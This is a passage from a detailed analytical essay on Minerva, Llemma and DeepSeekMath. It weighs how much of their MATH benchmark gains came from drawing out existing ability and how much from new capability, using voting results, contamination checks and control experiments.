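With one answer per problem, no Minerva model matched the lowest-scoring student's 40%. With voting, the two larger models passed it, but neither came near the second-lowest human score, 65%. The 40% is uncertain, however, and the 95% interval for the student's score easily includes Minerva 540B's single-answer score of 33.6%.

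Voting raised accuracy a lot because Minerva's wrong answers varied more than its right ones. Without the SymPy step, a single random sample from Minerva 62B was right 21.8% of the time, and always picking the most probable next token gave 26.5%. A vote over 256 samples gave 42.0%. Choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest probability gave only 23.8%, so agreement between samples was a much better guide to the right answer than the model's own probabilities. Voting over 64 samples reached 97% of the accuracy of voting over many more, so Minerva 540B lost little accuracy by using only 64.

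Lewkowycz and colleagues write that Minerva's performance is "still well below human performance", and Google's blog post says much the same of language models in general. The researchers also tested Minerva on school exams. On Poland's 2022 national mathematics exam, Minerva 62B scored 57%, equal to the 2021 national average, and Minerva 540B scored 65%. Google left out three problems that relied on graphs and reworded the multiple-choice questions as text problems, so the match with the average is only approximate. On a British exam for 16-year-olds, Minerva 540B earned 38 of the 46 points available for problems that did not depend on images. The whole exam was worth 80 points.

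Further training raised the single-answer MATH score by 12.6 points for the 8B model, 23.2 for the 62B and 24.8 for the 540B. The 540B model gained the most despite the shortest training, improving by about 0.95 points per billion tokens, compared with about 0.08 for the 8B. The largest PaLM may already have had more mathematical ability to draw out. But larger models also tend to learn more from each token, so the pattern fits new capability too.

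The mathematical training text alone did not determine the result. Minerva 8B made more passes over it than Minerva 62B and still did much worse. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at 216 problems on which each model had a clear most common answer and only one model's was right. Minerva 62B was right on 201 of them. The smaller model's mistakes on those 201 were mostly faulty reasoning (82) and faulty calculation (70).

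### Fine-tuning PaLM on MATH instead

Google also fine-tuned the original PaLM 8B and Minerva 8B on the training problems in MATH. The fine-tuning ran for up to 3,000 steps of 128 sequences each, enough to cover the 7,500 problems about 50 times. Google tried three versions, which differed in the prompt that preceded each problem.

| | PaLM 8B | Minerva 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, four examples in the prompt | 1.5% | 14.1% |
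| Fine-tuned with the same four examples | 5.6% | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuned with four random examples | 4.4% | 12.9% |
| Fine-tuned without examples | 5.6% | 13.0% |

Fine-tuning raised PaLM's score by 4.1 points, about a third of the 12.6-point gap to Minerva. Fine-tuning did not improve Minerva's scores, and their small drops could be partly due to chance. Lewkowycz and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning becomes less useful as the earlier training text gets better and more varied.

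MATH's training problems probably taught PaLM things that Minerva had already learned, such as how to lay out a solution, how to use LaTeX and some common methods. That part of Minerva's gain did not need 38.5 billion tokens, but it may not all be elicitation, since some of those methods may have been new to PaLM. The remaining two thirds of the gain are more likely to be new capability. With the same fine-tuning, Minerva solves 13.4% of the problems and PaLM solves 5.6%. If PaLM had the ability and lacked only the format, it should have scored higher after so much practice with the format.

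The 5.6% score may not have been the best PaLM 8B could do. The fine-tuned GPT-2 of 2021 had reached 6.9% with less than a fifth as many parameters. GPT-2's earlier training on mathematical exercises may explain its lead, and Google used a different marking program, but it is still odd that a much larger and newer model did worse. The fine-tuning recipe may have suited PaLM poorly. Google reports that PaLM's accuracy kept improving while its loss on the test problems got worse, a sign that the model was overfitting to the training solutions. On the other hand, Google used test-set accuracy to choose which version of each fine-tuned model to report, which tends to make fine-tuning look slightly better than it is.

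The figure of a third also depends on the scale. Fine-tuning multiplied PaLM's odds of a correct answer by 3.9, and mathematical pretraining multiplied them by 10.8, so on a log-odds scale fine-tuning covered 57% of the distance (log 3.9 ÷ log 10.8). Neither scale is the right one for a benchmark average, and the choice makes a big difference when scores are this close to zero.

The experiment covers only the smallest model, which never came near a human score. PaLM 540B may have had far more hidden ability than PaLM 8B, in which case fine-tuning could have closed more of its gap. Google does not report fine-tuning either of the larger sizes, so this comparison cannot show whether the further training elicited existing ability or added new ability in the two models that passed 40%.

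### Looking for memorized problems

If Minerva's training text contained the test problems and their solutions, its gain would show neither elicitation nor new capability. The papers in the collection date from February 2021 or earlier, before Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, so they cannot include the dataset. The web pages date from as late as January 2022 and could include it. The contest problems in MATH are also older than the dataset, and some are on the web. Lewkowycz and colleagues made three checks for this problem, all on Minerva 62B.

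The Minerva researchers first searched the training text for test problems. From the problems the model solved, they took the 100 on which its sampled answers agreed most often, because they expected a model to be most consistent about answers it had memorized. They compared each problem and its solution with every chunk of the training web pages using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences two texts share. Then they read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained the test problem.

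This search covered 2% of the test set and left out the arXiv papers. It may also have missed copies, depending on the chunk length, which is 500 characters in the paper's main text but 500 words in the appendix. BLEU scores fall when two texts differ greatly in length. With 500-word chunks, even an exact copy of a 100-word problem and solution would score about 20 at most, and looser matches of a more similar length could rank above it. The search would work much better with 500-character chunks, which are roughly 80 to 100 words long.

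In the next check, Google took twenty problems that Minerva had solved by voting and changed either the wording or the numbers. In one original problem, a basketball player doubles her free throws at each practice and makes 48 at the fifth, and the question is how many she made at the first, which is 3. In the altered version, she triples them each time and makes 54 at the third practice, so the answer is 6. Over 64 samples per problem, accuracy was similar on the original and altered versions, with no clear advantage for the originals.

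Larger changes did lower accuracy somewhat, for example when the problem became one about tennis serves. Because the new versions may have been harder, Lewkowycz and colleagues do not treat this drop as clear evidence of memorization. The drop may also reflect how they chose the problems. The model had solved all of them, so almost any change was more likely to make a problem harder for the model than easier. That makes the result for the small changes more convincing. But twenty problems are enough to detect only widespread memorization. A random twenty would include no memorized answers only about 5% of the time if one in seven of Minerva's correct answers came from memory, but more than a third of the time if one in twenty did.

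The last check compared Minerva's solutions with the official ones. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of the model's 256 samples was correct and had a BLEU score of 80 or more against the official solution. These solutions tended to be short, and two people can easily write the same line of algebra. When Google removed the samples most like the official solutions and repeated the majority vote, accuracy stayed similar even at fairly low limits on similarity. If Minerva 62B had memorized all 160 problems and answered every one correctly by majority vote, counting them as wrong would lower its score from 43.4% to 40.2%.

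Together, the checks make it unlikely that copied test problems produced most of Minerva's gain. They cannot rule out that copying added a few points, which is all that separates Minerva 62B from the lowest human score. The checks are also weaker evidence about Minerva 540B. It trained on the text fewer times, which reduces the risk, but larger models generally memorize more of their training data.

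### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Google's researchers read 100 of Minerva 62B's solutions, 20 at each difficulty level, and estimated the share of correct answers that came with wrong or incomplete reasoning. That share was under 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5, the hardest. Weighted by how often the model was right at each level, the average is 8%. The level 5 figure is very uncertain because 30% of 20 solutions is only six.

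If the same 8% applies to voting, the share of problems that Minerva 62B solved with sound reasoning falls from 43.4% to 39.9%, just below the lowest student's score, and Minerva 540B's share falls from 50.3% to 46.3%. The human scores include no such correction, so the uncorrected figures are fairer to compare.

False positives matter much more for pass@256, which was 84.5% for Minerva 62B. To estimate how many of these successes were real, Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at the most doubtful cases, the 270 problems where only one sample had the right answer and the vote chose a different answer. They read 25 of the samples with the right answer. Eleven were correct, and four more were correct but skipped steps. Four had the right idea with a minor mistake, four used a wrong method, and two depended on a diagram.

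Minerva reached the correct answer to one problem by a wrong method. The problem asks how many integers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. The range contains 226 integers, four of which are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Minerva instead cubed 25 and 250, gave the logarithms of the results as 4 and 7, and calculated that there were 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes. It then correctly subtracted 4 from 226 to get 222.

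Google put the false-positive rate in this sample at roughly 30%. Voting had already solved about 43% of the problems, and pass@256 added another 41%, so the corrected estimate is

0.92 × 43% + 0.70 × 41% ≈ 68%.

The appendix gives this sum as 65%, which looks like an arithmetic slip, since the main text puts the estimate at more than 68%. The estimate also depends on how strictly the 25 samples are judged. Counting solutions with minor mistakes as sound gives a false-positive rate of 24% and an estimate of about 71%, while counting them as unsound gives a rate of 40% and an estimate of about 64%. Google treats its figure as a minimum because most of the other problems had several correct samples, which makes lucky answers less likely.

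A separate result from Minerva 62B supports the same conclusion. For 64.9% of the problems, the right answer was among the five most common in its 256 samples. The model could therefore produce the right answer to roughly two thirds of MATH problems while solving 27.6% on the first try, so continued pretraining left a lot for later methods to elicit. Determining whether PaLM could already solve those problems would require PaLM 62B's own pass@256 with the same correction for false positives, which the paper doesn't give.

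### The missing controls

Minerva's best scores combine two changes, mathematical training and majority voting. Separating their effects requires scores for both PaLM and Minerva, each with and without voting. The paper reports three of these four scores for MATH and all four for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where voting used 40 samples for both models.

| | One answer | Majority voting |
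|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: PaLM 540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K: Minerva 540B | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH: PaLM 540B | 8.8% | not reported |
| MATH: Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% |

On GSM8K, voting alone raised PaLM's score by 17.9 points, and mathematical training alone raised it by 2.3. Someone who compared only PaLM's single answers with Minerva's voted answers would see a gain of 22 points and might credit it to the mathematical training, although voting gave PaLM most of that gain without further training.

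On MATH, though, voting almost certainly could not have raised PaLM's score above the lowest human score, 40%, as it raised Minerva's. Voting multiplied the three Minerva scores by between 1.5 and 1.8. At that rate, PaLM 540B would reach 13 to 16%, and it would need a factor of 4.5 to reach 40%. PaLM's missing score with voting would still help measure how much of Minerva's 50.3% came from each change.

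LLaMA, a general-purpose model from Meta, is a partial stand-in. Its 65B version is about the size of Minerva 62B but had no separate mathematical training. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that LLaMA 65B scored 50.9% on GSM8K and 10.6% on MATH with one answer per problem, against Minerva 62B's 52.4% and 27.6%. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 65B model beat Minerva 62B on GSM8K, which must refer to voting, since its single-answer score was lower. General training plus voting was therefore enough to match Minerva on school word problems, but Minerva kept a large lead in single answers on competition problems. *Llemma* (2023) also omits voting scores for its starting models, for lack of computing power.

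The other missing control is a PaLM trained for equally long on additional general text. Minerva 8B had 164 billion extra tokens, and some of its improvement might have come from more training of any kind. Google also cut the learning rate to a tenth for a short stretch at the end of each run, which tends to improve a model whatever the text is about. A control run with the same schedule would show how much of the gain depended on mathematical text.

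Later general models show that a model can reach scores like Minerva's without a separate stage of mathematical training. *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023) gives single-answer MATH scores of 33.2% for PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, and 42.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4. PaLM 2 roughly equalled Minerva 540B. But these models are weak evidence about what PaLM would have gained from more training on its original data mix, because they differ from PaLM in much more than the length of their training, and general training data can include a lot of mathematics.

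As a third control, to test the effect of learning the notation, Google could have trained PaLM on the same pages after ordinary cleaning, without their formulas, and compared the result with Minerva. The GSM8K scores provide some evidence, since those problems use everyday words and need almost no LaTeX. PaLM 62B went from 33.0% to 52.4% on GSM8K after the mathematical training, so learning the notation cannot explain the whole improvement at that size. PaLM 540B gained only 2.3 points on GSM8K but 24.8 on MATH. This could mean that notation mattered a great deal, or that the largest PaLM already knew elementary arithmetic and learned more advanced material from the new text.

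### What forecasters expected in 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of MATH, had paid for predictions of progress on the benchmark. In August 2021, his research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best MATH score on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt had thought the 2025 figure surprisingly high. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, nearly matching the 2025 prediction three years early.

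The result lay in the far tail of the forecasters' distribution. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which made some of them look more certain than they were. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid separately, faced no such limit and gave the score only about a one in four chance of passing 50.3% even by 2026.

The timing was a coincidence, and the forecasters' error depended heavily on this one paper. If Google had waited one more day, the best published score would probably still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have been too optimistic. PaLM 540B's single-answer score of 8.8% was also below the 12.7% they had forecast. Mathematical training raised it to 33.6%, and voting accounted for the rest of the gain. General models were also improving. In the same tests, davinci-002, an OpenAI model already on sale, solved 19.1% with one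 answer. The forecasters' error therefore does not help decide between elicitation and new capability, because people who extrapolate scores can fail to predict either one.

A year later, the record was 69.6%, above the second-lowest student's 65%. OpenAI set it with a version of GPT-4 trained further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva 540B. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) attributes the gain mainly to other factors, including a stronger starting model and fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions. He adds that GPT-4's original training, which OpenAI has not described in enough detail for anyone to check, may have included a lot of mathematics. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the record at the start of 2025, resolved at 94.8%.

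## Llemma: Code Llama trained further on open mathematical text

Google never released Minerva's weights or training text. *Llemma* repeated Minerva's approach in 2023. Researchers from Princeton, the open-source group EleutherAI and several other institutions trained Code Llama, Meta's open programming model, further on mathematical text and published the weights, text and software. Llemma has versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters. The larger one solved 25.0% of the MATH test problems with one answer each. With majority voting it solved 43.1%, just above the lowest human score.

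### Proof-Pile-2 and its web pages

The training text, Proof-Pile-2, contains 55 billion tokens: 29 billion from arXiv papers, 15 billion from web pages and 11 billion of mathematical code. The code ranges from numerical programs in Python and Fortran to formal proofs written in languages that let a computer check every step.

The web pages come from *OpenWebMath*, a dataset that Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 200 billion pages. Like Google, they had to keep the formulas intact. The tags that Google's pipeline relied on were rare in Common Crawl, which stores pages before a browser runs their scripts, so they looked for the symbols that people type around a formula, such as dollar signs. They also recovered formulas from image URLs.

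Paster and colleagues first ran a quick filter that kept only pages with signs of mathematics, such as common LaTeX commands. They then scored the remaining English pages with MathScore, a classifier they had trained on pages with all the LaTeX removed to predict whether a page had contained any. They kept pages with formulas if the classifier gave a probability above 0.17, and pages without formulas only if it was above 0.8. Then they used a small language model to discard pages very unlike mathematical text, removed near-duplicates and inspected the biggest sites by hand.

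This left 14.7 billion tokens from 131,206 sites. Forums were the most common type of source, and 18% of the pages came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Forum pages often contain worked problems, so a model can learn from them both how to solve a problem and how to write out the solution.

Paster and colleagues tested OpenWebMath by training models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The model trained on OpenWebMath solved 5.6% of the level 1 algebra problems in MATH, while a model of the same design trained on 20 times as much general text solved 3.9%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 178 problems, so the lead may be only three problems. The firmer evidence is that the OpenWebMath model had lower perplexity in all seven MATH subjects. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means better predictions.

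Llemma's researchers chose the proportions of its training data by training Code Llama 7B briefly on six mixtures and measuring perplexity on the MATH training problems. The best mixture, with papers, web pages and code in the ratio 2:4:1, reached 1.478, and the worst reached 1.489. Every mixture contained all three types of data, so the comparison cannot show how much any of them contributed. Choosing the mixture this way also tuned the training towards MATH, but the differences were so small that this is unlikely to have had much effect.

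The final mix was about 54% web pages, 27% papers, 14% mathematical code and 5% general text and code. *Llemma* reports training on 200 billion tokens for the 7B model and 50 billion for the 34B. However, the 7B run failed after 42,000 of its planned 48,000 steps, so at 4 million tokens per step it trained on about 170 billion. The 7B model therefore went through the web pages about six times, and the 34B model not quite twice.

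### From Llama 2 to Llemma

Meta made Code Llama by further training Llama 2, its general-purpose model, on 500 billion tokens of code. The 7B scores therefore show the effect of two rounds of further training.

| | MATH, one answer | MATH, majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | not reported |
| Code Llama 7B | 4.5% | not reported |
| Llemma 7B | 18.0% | 33.5% |
| Code Llama 34B | 12.2% | not reported |
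| Llemma 34B | 25.0% | 43.1% |

The code training raised the 7B model's score by 1.3 points, and the mathematical training raised it by 13.5 points with about a third as many tokens. Evidently, not all additional training produces such a gain. This comparison partly supplies a control that Minerva lacked, though code differs from general text, and the code training may have prepared the model to learn mathematics faster.

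With voting, Llemma 34B nearly matched Minerva 62B's score of 43.4% using about half the parameters. Llemma's 3.1-point lead over the lowest-scoring student is small compared with the uncertainty in that student's score.

### Test problems in the training text

Because the training text is public, the Llemma researchers could search it for the whole MATH test set, whereas Google had checked 100 problems. They looked for any run of 30 words or symbols that a test problem or its official solution shared with a web page or code file. The web pages matched 348 problem statements (about 7% of the test set) and 34 solutions. The code files added at most three problems and one solution.

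The Llemma team then read 100 of the matches between a problem and a web page. In 49 cases the page had a different solution from the official one but the same answer, and in one case it had the same solution. Another 41 pages had no solution, and nine had a wrong or missing answer. So Llemma had trained on correct answers to a fair number of test problems.

These matches do not seem to have helped. *Llemma* compares the 34B model's accuracy on problems with and without a match.

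| Difficulty | Problems with a match | Accuracy with a match | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11 | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| Level 2 | 28 | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| Level 3 | 56 | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Level 4 | 94 | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| Level 5 | 181 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The model solved 60 of the 370 matched problems, about as many as it would have solved at its accuracy on unmatched problems of the same levels. Chance could hide an advantage of around 13 problems, but that would add less than 0.3 points to the full test score. One matched problem is to find the sum of all integers k for which a certain triangle has an area below 20. A forum page in the training text has a worked solution with the correct answer, −120, but Llemma 7B made algebra mistakes and answered 10.

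The search cannot find reworded problems or problems shorter than 30 words, and it left out the arXiv papers. The accuracy comparison covers only single answers, so memorization could have affected the vote more. The researchers repeated the analysis with runs of 20 words and with the 7B model and got similar results.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) provides an outside check on easier problems, using 1,205 newly commissioned word problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, a sign that they had overfitted to it. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although these models assigned the GSM8K test text an unusually high probability. This supports the finding that a little overlap need not inflate a score, but the study did not test competition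 problems.

### Code Llama with Python

If Code Llama could already do the mathematics and was only bad at calculating, having Python do the calculations should bring it level with Llemma. The Llemma researchers tested this with a prompt whose examples describe each step in words and then carry it out in Python. The model writes a program in the same style, and the program's output counts as its answer.

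| | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| Llemma 7B | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| Code Llama 34B | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| Llemma 34B | 25.0% | 27.1% |

Using Python raised Code Llama's score by 12.7 points at 7B and 11.3 at 34B, almost as much as the mathematical training did. In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) got similar scores for Code Llama with Python, 16.6% at 7B and 23.9% at 34B. Solving a problem this way requires turning it into a correct program, which Code Llama could do for about one problem in six at 7B and nearly one in four at 34B. It therefore understood those problems well enough to set them up before the mathematical training.

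However, Python replaces more than arithmetic. To solve the remainder problem from the human test on paper, a person needs to notice that the terms can be grouped in threes. A programmer can instead run `sum(2**i for i in range(101)) % 7`, which gives 3. Gou and colleagues note that programs can solve many number theory problems by brute force. For algebra, a model can pass its equations to the SymPy library without having learned how to solve them. Code Llama's success with Python is therefore weak evidence that it could have found a solution without it.

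The two gains overlap a lot. If Python and mathematical training had helped with entirely different problems, Llemma 7B with Python would have scored about 4.5 + 12.7 + 13.5 = 30.7%, and the 34B model about 36.3%. They scored 21.5% and 27.1%. Many of the problems that Llemma learned to solve in writing were probably ones that Code Llama could already solve with a program. The mathematical training may also have weakened Llemma's programming, which would lower its score with Python. The paper gives only totals, but anyone could use the public weights to list the problems each model solved, which would settle this.

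An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* by Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggests that solving problems with programs and solving them in writing are largely separate skills. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of code. Its MATH score with Python rose from 2.3% to 10.0%, but its score without tools rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%. A further 150 billion tokens of mathematics raised the score without tools to 15.3%, while the score with Python fell to 9.4%. Code Llama's score with Python probably also comes in large part from its training on code, and its near tie with Llemma may be partly a coincidence.

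When Llemma and Code Llama can both use Python, Llemma leads by 4.3 points at 7B and 3.6 at 34B. This lead is the part of Llemma's gain that Python cannot replace, and it may be even smaller. Shao and colleagues report lower scores for Llemma with Python, 18.6% at 7B and 26.3% at 34B, which would cut the lead to 1.4 and 2.8 points. But their Code Llama scores match the earlier ones to the decimal, so they may have copied them. If they did, the smaller leads come from comparing results from two different test set-ups.

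Code Llama could also do much better with Python than it did with the few-shot prompt. Gou and colleagues had GPT-4 solve training problems from MATH and GSM8K in a mixture of words and Python, kept 16,000 correct solutions and fine-tuned Code Llama on them. Its MATH score rose to 40.2% at 7B and 47.4% at 34B, far above Llemma's with Python. Adding solutions that fine-tuned Code Llama models had written or corrected raised the scores to 44.6% and 50.8%. This second step looks like elicitation, since the new solutions came from the same family of models. The first is harder to classify because Code Llama could have learned new methods from GPT-4's solutions.

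These scores depended on Python. When Gou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on MATH problems, solutions with Python scored 29 points higher than solutions in words alone. The students in the human test had no calculator, so a score with Python does not show that a model has matched any of them.

The Python results show that Code Llama already understood many of the problems, so this part of Llemma's gain was probably elicitation. They do not show that Code Llama could write out a long derivation, which Llemma may have learned to do from the mathematical text.

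### Unfinished answers on the SAT

Some of Code Llama's low scores had little to do with mathematics. The Llemma researchers also tested models on 32 multiple-choice questions from the May 2023 SAT, an American university entrance exam held after they had collected their training text. Guessing randomly among four options would get eight right on average. Llama 2 7B got eight, Code Llama 7B got three and Llemma 7B got 17. According to *Llemma*, Code Llama scored so low largely because it often failed to end its reasoning with a valid answer. A model can learn to do that from a handful of examples, as in the earlier calculation about unfamiliar answer formats.

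By a rough calculation, replacing every answer that Code Llama got wrong or left out with a random guess would have gained it about seven marks, for a total of ten. That would close half the gap to Llemma's 17 without any more mathematical skill. The other seven marks require working out the answer, although Code Llama might have earned some of them too if it had finished its reasoning. These proportions are imprecise because the test has only 32 questions, and the 95% interval for Llemma's score runs from about 36% to 69%.

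The larger Code Llama had less of this problem. It got 13 questions right, well above chance, and Llemma 34B got 23. The 34B model's MATH gain is therefore less likely to come from learning to finish an answer. For the 7B model, the paper does not report how many MATH solutions ended without an answer, so the share of its 13.5-point gain that came from format is unknown.

### Formal proofs

Formal proofs rule out lucky answers, because a proof-checking program accepts only valid steps. The Llemma researchers used miniF2F, a set of 488 statements from competitions and university courses. In one test, the model received a statement and a proof in ordinary language, and had to write a proof for the checker Isabelle. In the other, it proposed one step at a time for the checker Lean, and a search program combined the steps into a proof.

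| | Isabelle | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 17.6% | 20.5% |
| Llemma 7B | 22.1% | 26.2% |
| Code Llama 34B | 18.0% | 22.1% |
| Llemma 34B | 21.3% | 25.8% |

Llemma did slightly better in every comparison. The largest gain, from 20.5% to 26.2%, is 14 theorems if the test half of miniF2F has 244 statements. Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic prover, proved 20.5% without any language model. Llemma 7B and Sledgehammer together proved 27.5%, so the model found some proofs that Sledgehammer missed.

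Format also complicates the Lean results. Proof-Pile-2 contains over 1.5 billion tokens of formal mathematics, including pairs of a Lean proof state and the next step, which is the task in the Lean test. Lean is rare in ordinary code collections, so Code Llama may have known the mathematics but not the language. These results show that Llemma learned to write formal proofs, but they are only weak evidence that it reasons better.

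### The same fine-tuning for both models

An appendix to *Llemma* reports an experiment that comes close to giving the original and the further-trained model the same fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llemma 7B on MetaMathQA, a set of worked problems aimed at MATH and GSM8K, with the settings an earlier team had used for Llama 2 7B.

| | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
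|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 19.4% | 11.8% | 66.4% |
| Llemma 7B | 18.0% | 25.2% | 36.4% | 66.5% |

After fine-tuning on MetaMathQA, Llemma's lead of almost 25 points over Llama 2 on school word problems disappeared. On MATH, the lead shrank from 14.8 points to 5.8, a drop of about 60%, or about 80% on a log-odds scale. For Minerva 8B, fine-tuning the original model on MATH had closed only a third of the gap in points. MetaMathQA was a better substitute for continued pretraining, either because it drew out more of what Llama 2 already knew or because it taught more.

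The remaining 5.8 points are the best evidence in the paper that pretraining added something that targeted practice did not. The comparison model started from Llama 2, though, so Llemma's lead also includes whatever it gained from Code Llama's 500 billion tokens of code. Fine-tuning Code Llama 7B on the same problems would have separated the effect of the code from that of the mathematical text, but the paper does not report that run. It does quote a score of 26.6% on MATH for Llama 2 70B after the same fine-tuning, only 1.4 points above the fine-tuned Llemma 7B, which has a tenth as many parameters.

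## DeepSeekMath: a 7-billion-parameter model and 120 billion tokens of web mathematics

The Llemma results do not fully separate the effect of mathematical text from that of earlier training on code. DeepSeek ran experiments that do, and that also control for extra training in general, as part of its work on DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model released in February 2024. After continued pretraining alone, the model solved 36.2% of the MATH test problems, above Minerva 540B's 33.6% but below the lowest human score. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised its score to 51.7% with one answer per problem, and majority voting raised it to 60.9%.

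### Four rounds of collecting web pages

Shao and colleagues took their text from Common Crawl, the public archive also used to build OpenWebMath. Removing duplicates left 40 billion pages. To find the mathematical ones, they used fastText, a small, fast classifier that scores a page based on its words and short word sequences. They trained it on 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath and 500,000 other pages from the archive, then ranked the 40 billion pages by score and kept the highest-ranked ones, which totaled 40 billion tokens.

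A classifier trained on one collection mostly finds more pages like those in it. So before the next round, the researchers grouped the archive by website and picked out the sites where the classifier had selected more than 10% of the pages. People then marked which sections of those sites contained mathematics, such as the questions on the forum MathOverflow. The researchers added the pages that the classifier had missed in these sections to its positive examples, retrained it, and searched the archive again. After four rounds, the collection had 120 billion tokens from 35.5 million pages, fewer than one in a thousand of the pages in the archive. They stopped because the third round had already found nearly 98% of the material.

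Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaMath*, ran into the same problem when they built an open corpus of 371 billion tokens with DeepSeek's classifier settings. Their classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed pages and false alarms, was over 90% on pages like its training examples but 81.8% on papers, textbooks and forum posts from other collections. They raised the second score to 98.8% by cleaning the text differently and adjusting the training.

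To keep test problems out of the corpus, DeepSeek deleted any passage that shared a run of ten words with a question or answer from benchmarks such as MATH and GSM8K. Llemma had searched for runs of 30 words. Even the ten-word rule misses lightly edited copies. If someone changes the 9th and 17th words of a 25-word problem, no unchanged run is longer than eight words, so the problem stays in. The rule also misses translations, which matters because the corpus contains a lot of Chinese.

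DeepSeek has not published the corpus, so outsiders cannot search it as they can Llemma's. *Omni-MATH* (2024) tested the finished model for memorization on a separate set of problems, drawn from olympiads, by checking whether models could continue the text of a problem and its solution word for word. The rate for DeepSeekMath was 0.23%, among the lowest of the mathematical models tested. This suggests that the model memorizes little in general, but the check did not cover the MATH test set.

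### 120 billion tokens of text, 500 billion tokens of training

The corpus holds 120 billion tokens, but DeepSeek trained the model on 500 billion. Of those, 56%, or 280 billion, came from the corpus, so training covered the corpus about 2.3 times. Another 20% was ordinary program code from GitHub, 10% was arXiv papers, 10% was general web text in English and Chinese, and 4% was the mathematical code from Llemma's training set. About 350 billion of the 500 billion tokens were mathematical.

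The starting model had also seen plenty of mathematics. It was DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5, a general model that DeepSeek had trained on another 2 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), 70% of those tokens were source code and 7%, or about 140 billion, were mathematical prose. So the model that scored 12.5% on MATH had already trained on more mathematical prose than the new corpus contains, and the two may share some text. Its later gain cannot have come from seeing mathematics for the first time, and it may well have already had some unused ability.

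Its results with programs also suggest this. *DeepSeek-Coder* reports that the starting model solved 24.7% of MATH by writing programs, twice its score without them. After the mathematical training, it solved 31.4% with Python, a gain of 6.7 points, compared with 23.7 points without tools. The real gain with Python is probably smaller, because the second score comes from a different test set-up that seems more generous. Code Llama 7B scored 12.1% in the first set-up and 17.2% in the second. As with Llemma, the model may already have been able to solve many of the problems with a program before it learned to solve them in writing.

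### The MATH score at each stage

| Stage | Training material | MATH | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 12.5% | |
| Continued pretraining | 500 billion tokens | 36.2% | 23.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 776,000 examples | 46.8% | 10.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 144,000 questions | 51.7% | 4.9 |
| Majority voting, 64 samples | none | 60.9% | 9.2 |

Continued pretraining produced 60% of the improvement in single-answer scores. The model passed the lowest human score, 40%, only after fine-tuning, and it never reached the second lowest, 65%. Shao and colleagues report voting scores for the fine-tuned and final models but not for the model straight after continued pretraining, which scored 36.2% with single answers. Voting multiplied Minerva 540B's score by 1.5, and the same factor would have raised that 36.2% to about 54%.

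The learning rate may account for a little of the 23.7 points. DeepSeek lowered it at the end of the starting model's training, but DeepSeekMath was trained from a copy saved just before that cut. Shao and colleagues tested both versions, and the late cut alone raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 42.9% to 49.1%. DeepSeekMath's own training also ended with a cut, which could explain some of the gain on MATH if the 12.5% is the score of the version without one. If the 12.5% is the finished version's score, the copy DeepSeekMath started from may have scored even lower.

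### Controls on a 1.3-billion-parameter model

DeepSeek trained a general model of 1.3 billion parameters for just as long on other text, but it did not do this with the 7B model.

| Further training of the 1.3B model | MATH | GSM8K | MATH with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| 400 billion tokens of general text | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| 400 billion of general text, then 150 billion of mathematics | 14.4% | 19.1% | 6.7% |
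| 400 billion of code | 3.6% | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| 400 billion of code, then 150 billion of mathematics | 15.3% | 21.9% | 9.4% |
| 150 billion of mathematics | 13.1% | 20.5% | 6.5% |
| 400 billion of code and 150 billion of mathematics, mixed | 12.1% | 17.6% | 13.5% |

Training on general text raised the MATH score by 0.2 points, or about ten problems out of 5,000, which could easily be chance. Training on mathematical text raised it by 10.1 points with well under half as many tokens. Of all the experiments on Minerva, Llemma and DeepSeekMath, these runs give the best evidence that the content of the training text matters. They had the same starting model, developer and test. As far as the paper specifies, they also had the same learning-rate schedule, so the schedule cannot explain the difference. Neither can longer training, since the run on general text was longer. Minerva had no such control,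 and Llemma had only a rough one.

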